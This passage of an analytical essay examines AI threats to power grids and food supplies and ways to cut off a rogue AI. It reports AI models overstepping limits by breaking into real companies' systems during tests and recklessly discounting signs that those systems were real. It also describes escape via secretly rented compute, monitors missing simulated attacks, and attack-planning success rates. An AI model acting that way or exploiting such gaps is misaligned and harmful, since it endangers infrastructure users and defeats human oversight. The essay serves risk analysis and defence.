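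All of this is evidence about human misuse. People chose the victims, for money or for political reasons, and AI made some of the work quicker. It is relevant to misaligned AI only for what it shows about ability, since an AI acting for itself would have the same skills and wouldn't need to find a human willing to use them.

### Tests on simulated plants

The security company Frenos measured planning ability more systematically, in 16,980 tests of ten AI models. It told each model about an industrial target, the access an attacker already had, the actions available and a goal, and asked it to plan a sequence of steps. Frenos then used a simulation to check whether the plan would have reached the goal. Three models succeeded in around 90% of attempts, but the rest did far worse, according to scores in Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*.

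| Models | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The six frontier models average about 57%, and the headline figure of 90% describes only half of them. The total of 16,980 tests is also less impressive than it sounds, because Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that only 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, while 13,884 were individual decisions and 576 were simulated runs. If Frenos divided the planning attempts evenly, each model made about 250.

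Low scores also offer limited reassurance, because a model can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 31.9% of attempts would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one workable plan in ten tries, if the tries were independent. An attacker who could tell good plans from bad ones might not need a better model. On a real system, though, a failed attempt could alert the staff.

Frenos sells software that looks for the routes an attacker could take through an industrial network, and its founder, Brian Proctor, told SecurityBrief Asia that new funding would pay for more AI research behind the product. So the company benefits when people believe that AI can plan such attacks. But it also published results that weaken that claim, including the low scores. It acknowledged that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and that the tests didn't show that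 AI could find a target or carry out an attack unaided. The main problem is that Frenos chose the tasks and kept the models' names secret, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison or tell whether a model scored 18% because it planned badly or because it often refused to help.

Booz Allen, a consulting firm that also sells cybersecurity services, ran a test that comes closer to a real attack. It built a mock factory in a laboratory, with hundreds of devices and a robotic arm, and gave frontier models almost no information about it. According to Help Net Security, the models achieved all eight goals the firm had set. In the last test they took control of the arm and moved it, after pausing for a person to approve. In one run, it took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the controls. Security tools slowed the models down, but the models often found another way.

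The two tests make a stronger case together than either does alone, because Booz Allen's models had to act as well as plan. But both tested only one target at a time, and a catastrophic blackout would require many attacks to succeed together. Both were also designed by companies with something to sell, and a skilled engineer could have done most of what Booz Allen's models did.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has less reason to exaggerate. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial system. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing a model could use, its performance improved by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. A test with a small budget could therefore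 understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. An AI that controlled a lot of computing could benefit in the same way.

### The French supermarkets

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, hackers made refrigerators overheat in supermarkets across France. Early reports put the number of stores at about 400 (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*), but the count later rose to about 700 sites. Some refrigerators reached 50°C, food spoiled, and about twenty fires started, according to KultureGeek's *Piratage des frigos en supermarchés*.

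La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) reported that in November the French authorities blamed two cyber units of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for sabotaging refrigerators at 700 supermarkets. The authorities cited traces of Persian in the attackers' systems, among other evidence, and Paris prosecutors have asked for international arrest warrants against the alleged leaders. Investigators have not publicly confirmed any use of AI.

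The attackers who hit refrigeration systems in French supermarkets may not have needed AI. The head of France's cybersecurity agency told senators that some of the equipment was directly reachable from the internet and had weak passwords, and several systems ran outdated software. In Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*, Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the security firm Synacktiv, said that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". He added that the manufacturer Danfoss had fixed similar flaws three years earlier, after Synacktiv reported them. Some refrigeration systems need a technician to update each device by hand, which helps explain why old flaws remain.

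This is evidence of vulnerability rather than evidence about AI, but it matters for the argument about coordination. Hitting 700 places at once is much easier when they share a weakness, so it may not take a large organisation. Refrigerators in shops are much easier to reach than the most important parts of a power grid, and the farms and mills behind the shops kept working. Still, an estimate of how hard it would be to attack many targets should account for how alike they are.

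### When tests reached real companies

The incidents that come closest to showing intent happened in AI companies' own tests. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed four cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to the Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

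Anthropic explained its four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases, which did not include a separate one reported by UK government testers.

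OpenAI called its Hugging Face incident "unprecedented". Others think the word "rogue" gives the models too much credit. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News (*Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*) that the agents did exactly what their training had taught them and that the test environment's security was extremely lax. He said OpenAI agents that had exchanged messages on a public wiki were also doing what they had learned in training, which had rewarded them for communicating. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed negligence for the Hugging Face hack.

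Misra and Anthropic may disagree less than they appear to. If a company rewards a model for completing hacking exercises, the model may learn to put completing an exercise ahead of staying within its limits, much as the coin-collecting agent learned the wrong goal. That is a form of misalignment, and putting such a model in an insecure test is also negligent, but neither implies that the model wants power.

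The models were pursuing tasks people had given them, and they were apparently not trying to make themselves harder to switch off or to weaken anyone's resistance. Anthropic's models had also been told that nothing around them was real. Their behavior under that impression is weak evidence of what they would do if they were sure that real people would be hurt. But they carried on despite some evidence that the systems were real, so the incidents don't show that they would have stopped if they had been sure.

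A reckless AI could do serious damage without seeking power. Suppose a power company's AI shut down a real grid because it believed it was practising on a simulated one. People would lose electricity as they would in an attack, but the AI would have no reason to prevent repairs, and engineers could start work as soon as they had disconnected it. In the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, calls the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents near-misses and describes the attacks as side effects of attempts to reach another goal. Simonovich also points out that an AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an intrusion.

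### What could happen next

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that a swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet might be only six to twelve months away, according to Gulf News. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes how an AI could escape its developer's control. It might arrange to run on rented cloud computers, and whoever was paying for them might not know. It could then spread by hacking more computers or getting money. Aguirre doubts that an AI would have a clear motive to hack a hospital, but he sees obvious motives for people who want ransoms or have political aims.

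John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the idea of a model copying itself around the world completely unrealistic at present. The strongest models need huge data centres, and few places can host them. An AI trying to survive without human industry would face the same obstacle. A model could get around part of it by renting space in a data centre, but a bill for thousands of chips is hard to hide. The obstacle will shrink if developers keep finding ways to run equally capable models on less hardware. Thickstun's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that models could copy themselves this way soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could in ten years.

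METR reached a similar conclusion in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

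METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's view is compatible with the laboratory results, since a model could take over a factory network in 16 minutes and still be unable to evade its developer for months, control enough machines to survive and defeat people trying to stop it.

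If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve, unless alignment and monitoring improve too. METR judged only Anthropic's models as of July, and the company has announced newer ones since.

### What evidence of intent would look like

A break-in is good evidence that an AI wants power only if an AI that didn't want power would be much less likely to commit one. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that a model wants power for itself. In a badly secured hacking test, a model that wanted power might break out 60% of the time, and a merely reckless one 30% of the time. Seeing the model break out should raise our estimate only to about 2%.

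Suppose the model finishes its task and then secretly rents computers to run a copy of itself. If a power-seeking model would do this 20% of the time and a reckless one 0.1% of the time, an initial 1% probability that the model is power-seeking should rise to about 67%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a dramatic hack can be weaker evidence of intent than secretly renting computers.

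For infrastructure, the most worrying sign would be an AI damaging or threatening a service in a way that did not help with its assigned task but protected the AI from being switched off. It would be worse if the AI hid what it had done, or if copies working on unrelated tasks did similar things. A blackout that a model caused on someone's orders would instead be evidence of misuse, and one that it caused by mistake, then reported and helped engineers fix, would be evidence of unreliability.

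Researchers could look for this difference by putting a model in charge of a simulated grid and telling it, in half the runs, that its operators were about to replace it. If the model interfered with the grid much more often in those runs, avoiding replacement would be a likely motive. The result would still be hard to interpret, because a model that suspected a test might behave unusually well, or might play the villain, as Levin thinks some misbehaving AIs do. Companies' records of how models behave in ordinary work may therefore be more informative than staged scenarios, though models would seldom face a truly dangerous choice there.

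Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good intent than it seems, because an AI that wanted power would have reason to hide that aim until it could succeed. If an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI wants power, and such an AI would give itself away in only one test out of ten, passing one test should lower that estimate only to about 0.9%. Passing many different tests would lower it further, unless the AI could recognise them all as tests.

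## Protecting food and power supplies

Tests can't yet reliably show whether an AI is power-seeking, so protections that work against any attacker are especially valuable. A spare grid transformer is equally useful after a storm, a criminal attack, or an attack by a misaligned AI.

### Keeping the power on

Some recent attackers got in through equipment that had little need to be online, such as refrigerators in French supermarkets. Companies can often block this route fairly cheaply by separating the machinery that runs a plant from the office network and the internet. This is less convenient, because an engineer who now adjusts a distant pump from a desk would have to drive to it.

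Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests a stricter rule for electricity. People would be able to shut down every large power station and grid quickly, by physical means that hacking couldn't override. Restarting one would take two people, each proving their identity in person. These defences rely on physical limits, so they might hold even against an attacker much cleverer than the defenders. But the two-person rule could delay repairs after ordinary blackouts if one person couldn't reach the site.

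Strengthening the grid itself costs much more. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that protecting the US grid against solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space would cost roughly $20 billion, or about $60 per American. Protecting the whole world's grids would cost around $100 billion. Neither figure covers protection against hackers, so this spending wouldn't prevent the blackout GovAI imagines, in which hackers do $100 billion of damage. The $20 billion would be well spent if it had a better than one-in-five chance of preventing a similarly damaging blackout with another cause, but solar storms now look less dangerous than they did in 2021.

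Spare transformers help whatever caused the failure, since a new one can take one to two years to arrive. Companies could cover more failures by sharing their spares. If ten companies each kept two, a company that lost eight transformers would be six short, while a shared stock of 20 would cover the loss. Sharing works only if the spares fit other companies' systems, so agreeing on common designs might help as much as buying more spares. Even then, 20 spares would be far too few if all ten companies lost eight transformers at once.

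Local power matters most for services that keep people alive, such as waterworks and hospitals. Ordinary backup generators soon run out of fuel. A study summarised by ALLFED examines whether people could modify cars to generate electricity from wood gas, which would provide some power without diesel deliveries. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 review of how regions would cope with global catastrophes, lists plentiful local wood as an advantage, along with stocks of critical industrial goods that could last until people found substitutes. Regions that rely least on complicated technology and long supply chains would cope best, so it seems wise to choose backup equipment that local people can repair.

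### Food stocks and emergency foods

The United States could live on stored food for much longer than most countries could. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* estimates that US stocks in September, just before the main harvests, would feed everyone for 21 to 22 months. December stocks would last almost 70 months. These figures assume that people eat an average of 2,100 calories a day, cut household waste from about a third to 13%, and stop using crops for animal feed and fuel. Nearly all the stored food is crops. Slaughtering the country's chickens, pigs and cows would add only about 44 days, because people couldn't process and store most of the meat before it spoiled.

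Extra fishing might provide another month of food, and turning wood into sugar another three. Factories that now make ethanol, beer or paper could make the sugar after some conversion. In theory they could supply about half the country's calories for a year, using 40% of the wood Americans already harvest.

For the longer term, the study's most promising food is bacteria grown on natural gas, which companies already produce mainly for animal feed. Feeding all Americans this way would take about 16% of the country's gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion of new factories, or roughly $1,600 per person. Growing enough crops indoors under lamps would take almost seven times as much electricity as the country generates. The bacteria don't provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements. If the disaster came when stocks were lowest, there would be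 so little time that engineers would need to have the factory plans ready. Drawing up those plans and building a pilot plant now would cost a tiny fraction of the $530 billion.

All of this depends on working industry. Gas-fed bacteria could help people who had lost their farmland but still controlled some gas and electricity, though the bacteria would be useless in a long blackout.

Without industry, people would need simpler methods. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest planting more beans and peas, which add nitrogen to the soil, and more potatoes, yams and other crops that yield many calories per hectare. Farmers could fertilise fields with wood ash. To clear land without power tools, they could cut a ring of bark from each tree, let the tree dry out and burn it. Sailing ships and animal-drawn carts could carry food to the cities. ALLFED reports that large seaweed farms could be critical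 for feeding people and livestock after a catastrophe.

These methods would be much less useful if people heard about them only after eating their seed grain. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore propose a $5 million shortwave radio network with its own backup power. Ten stations would send instructions across oceans to 4,000 receivers, which would be connected to laptops and printers to print them. About 80% of the world's people would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without motor vehicles. Each receiver would serve about 1.6 million people on average, so volunteers would still have to copy the instructions and carry them from village to village.

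### Comparing preparation with AI safety research

Radios, tested instructions and government planning would together cost roughly $30 million to $50 million. In a 2021 study, Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether spending this money on these preparations would do more for humanity's long-term future than spending it on AI safety research. They ran the comparison with two sets of inputs, one from Anders Sandberg and one that combined Denkenberger's estimates with a poll at a 2018 conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

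| Average estimate | Denkenberger and the poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing nearly all industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Years that the preparation would last | 25 | 20 |
| Cost of preparation | $30 million | $50 million |
| Chance that the first dollar beats AI safety research | Over 99% | 99% |
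| Chance that the last dollar beats AI safety research | 88% | 50% |

Multiplying the first four rows gives the share of humanity's potential that preparation would save, about 0.5% with the first set of inputs and 0.004% with Sandberg's. The estimated benefit per dollar is about 200 times higher with the first set. The two sets differ most on how much of the loss preparation would prevent. The 40% figure comes from people who had just heard a presentation on the subject, so it may well be too high.

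The 88% and 50% figures apply only to the last dollar of the budget. The study assumes that the good done by each extra dollar falls in inverse proportion to the total already spent. People had spent less than $100,000 directly on this kind of preparation, so the next dollar would do about 300 times as much good as the thirty-millionth. For AI safety research, the study assumes that people have already spent $3 billion. Much of preparation's advantage therefore comes from how little people had spent on it.

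The probabilities can also mislead because they leave out the size of the benefit. With Sandberg's inputs, the last dollar spent on preparation has an even chance of doing more good than a dollar spent on AI safety research, but does only a twentieth as much good on average. The estimate for AI safety research includes a small chance of an enormous benefit, which raises its average. Somebody who wanted to do the most good on average would spend the first few million on preparation, then switch to AI safety research well before the budget ran out.

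The study's description of AI is outdated. It calls existing systems "narrow" and says they can generally do only one specific task, such as playing *Jeopardy!*. That clearly doesn't describe the models that broke into Hugging Face. If dangerous AI is closer than the study assumed, AI safety research may be worth more. But if people have now spent $6 billion on that research, the study's formula would halve the value of the next dollar.

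Denkenberger and colleagues checked their result by making several of their estimates about lost industry more pessimistic at once, but they did not test their estimates about AI in the same way, so the result is less robust than it sounds. With Sandberg's inputs, the first dollar spent on preparation does about 20 times as much good on average as one spent on AI safety research. That advantage would disappear if AI safety research were more than about 20 times as effective as they assumed. An error that large is possible, since the upper end of their range for AI safety research is about 600 times the lower end.

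Denkenberger and colleagues say that AI safety is more important overall and should get more money in total. Their case for spending the first few million dollars on radios and instructions still looks strong, and it doesn't depend on the world spending less on AI safety.

### What resilience can do against an AI

Grain stores and hand tools seem mostly useless against an AI that has already won, since it could seize the grain or cover the fields with its own factories. But people would have prepared before the AI won, and their preparation might affect whether it won at all.

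Before a takeover, resilience can make an attack less worthwhile. In the earlier example, attacking food and power would destroy a tenth of the AI's prize but raise its chance of winning from 40% to 60%, so the attack was worthwhile. If food stocks and quick repairs limited that chance to 44%, the AI's expected winnings would be 39.6% of the original prize, slightly less than the 40% it could expect without attacking. Threats would also be less effective, because officials with a year's food in store could more easily refuse to give in.

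Gruetzemacher adds that resilience makes a takeover harder to plan, because the AI can't be sure how people will cope. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. An AI might also act early if it saw people's defences improving. And if people relied on AI to manage the grain stores and emergency grids, a misaligned AI might already control them.

Resilient food and power supplies would mainly give people more time during a struggle with an AI. Suppose engineers needed ten weeks to remove the AI from the grid's computers. A city with only four weeks of food might have to surrender or restart the grid too soon, but twelve weeks of food could give the engineers time to finish. Local power could keep the waterworks running while they worked. Resilience would help less if the AI could destroy supplies faster than people could replace them.

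Food stores would do little to help survivors after a takeover. An AI with effectively all power could take the stores, and even a 22-month supply would run out if the AI kept control of the farmland. Seeds, tools and farming skills in remote places might still help survivors if the AI later broke down because it couldn't maintain its own machines.

Better defences might stop a very capable AI even after it had escaped its developer. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, expresses doubts about this and contrasts them with a more optimistic RAND paper. If such defences worked, they would also protect people from an obedient AI used by a rogue state or a power-seeking company. Nobody has shown that they would work, and they would have to cover far more than food and electricity.

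### Cutting off an AI

People could also use an AI's dependence on human industry against it. Until AIs become self-sufficient, they will need data centres, networks, power and the factories that supply them, but people need many of the same things to stay alive.

Stopping a single AI agent does civilians very little harm. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. But monitors miss a lot. When Anthropic's monitoring was tested on 40 simulated attacks, 20 escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight in all ten.

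Governments may require AI systems to have off switches. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, co-introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the idea. A switch could indeed do harm if hospitals or power companies had come to rely on the AI, or if an attacker got control of the switch.

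Another approach would be to control the chips. In 2024 the Center for New American Security proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Governments could then stop an AI by withholding the licence, without cutting off anyone's electricity. But countries would have to agree to build the mechanism into all advanced chips, and engineers would have to make it much harder to bypass than today's versions.

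If an AI had spread too widely for these methods, people would have to consider broader ones. Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes, from stopping an AI in a single data centre to shutting down power and production across whole countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might take alone at short notice: a worldwide internet shutdown, other AIs that hunt the rogue one, and nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics on the ground. The table combines the two accounts.

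| Measure | What it might do to the AI | Cost to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stop it in one data centre | End the incident, if people act early | Some online services fail |
| Shut down many data centres | Leave it with much less computing | Businesses and public services lose vital systems, and supply chains could fail within days |
| Shut down the internet | Stop copies from spreading and cooperating | Finance, traffic control, public safety and some utilities suffer severe disruption |
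| Release other AIs to hunt it | Remove copies, or use up the computing they need | Little if it works, but people might lose control of these AIs too |
| Shut down power grids | Stop computers that have no power of their own | Billions of people could lose food, water and medical care |
| Explode nuclear weapons in space | Damage unshielded electronics and the grid | Long blackouts, and possibly nuclear war |

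Vermeer concludes that none of the three worldwide measures is reliable. The nuclear option may be the worst, because large data centres are often in buildings that would shield their computers, while the power lines that people depend on would be exposed. Other countries might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack. Shutting down the internet would require many countries to cooperate, and a clever AI might find other ways to communicate. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. The shortwave radios that Denkenberger and colleagues propose would also be useful for this.

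Hunter AIs would probably harm civilians least, but nobody has shown that they would work. They could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power. But a hunter AI under tight human control might lose to a rogue AI without any limits, and loosening that control could create a second rogue AI.

A general blackout might also harm people before it affected the AI. In the German blackout scenario, most waterworks stop supplying much of their area within hours, but a data centre with its own generators could keep going until its fuel ran out. An AI with its own solar panels might be barely affected. Vermeer suggests that when people know where an AI is running, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a worldwide measure. Engineers could reduce the harm further by arranging in advance to disconnect data centres without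 blacking out the towns around them.

Turning the power back on would also be risky. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might hide copies of itself on ordinary devices, ready to restart when people relaxed. People could restore electricity first and reconnect the networks only after replacing suspect equipment. That would bring back water and light much sooner, though many companies would struggle without the internet.

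### Deciding when to pull the plug

Gruetzemacher proposes using a drastic measure only when the danger is at least as great as the harm the measure would do. Suppose an AI had a 1% chance of taking over and killing four billion people, which is an expected 40 million deaths. If shutting down the grid would kill 10 million people, the shutdown would need more than a 25% chance of stopping the AI to save more lives than it took. If food stocks and local power cut the deaths from a shutdown to two million, it would need only more than a 5% chance. These numbers are invented and leave out the loss of human control over the future, but they show how protecting civilians could make leaders more willing to act.

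Gruetzemacher thinks this readiness might also deter an AI by making the threat of a shutdown more believable. But leaders who were readier to act might respond to more false alarms, and each unnecessary shutdown could still kill two million people.

Governments might also threaten one another's AI projects. Under a 2025 proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that tried to dominate the world with advanced AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or, if that failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Governments would also track advanced chips, much as they track nuclear material, to keep them from rogue groups.

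Tracking chips or sabotaging an AI's training would do little harm to civilians. Bombing a power station that supplied both a data centre and a city would cause a blackout, and the country under attack might strike back. Building data centres far from cities, with their own power stations, would reduce that harm, but it would also make an AI inside them harder to cut off. The threat of such attacks could deter governments that still controlled their AI, which might give people more time for safety research, but it wouldn't deter an AI that had already escaped.

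Any of these responses could go wrong if people misjudged who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players acted as senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players chose incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. A government that blamed a foreign rival might retaliate against a country whose help it needed to stop the AI.

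Deciding too slowly is also dangerous. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before people detect the risk. It also finds no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. Governments could agree on thresholds now. They could also decide which waterworks and hospitals would keep their power during a shutdown, and who could order the rest of the grid back on.
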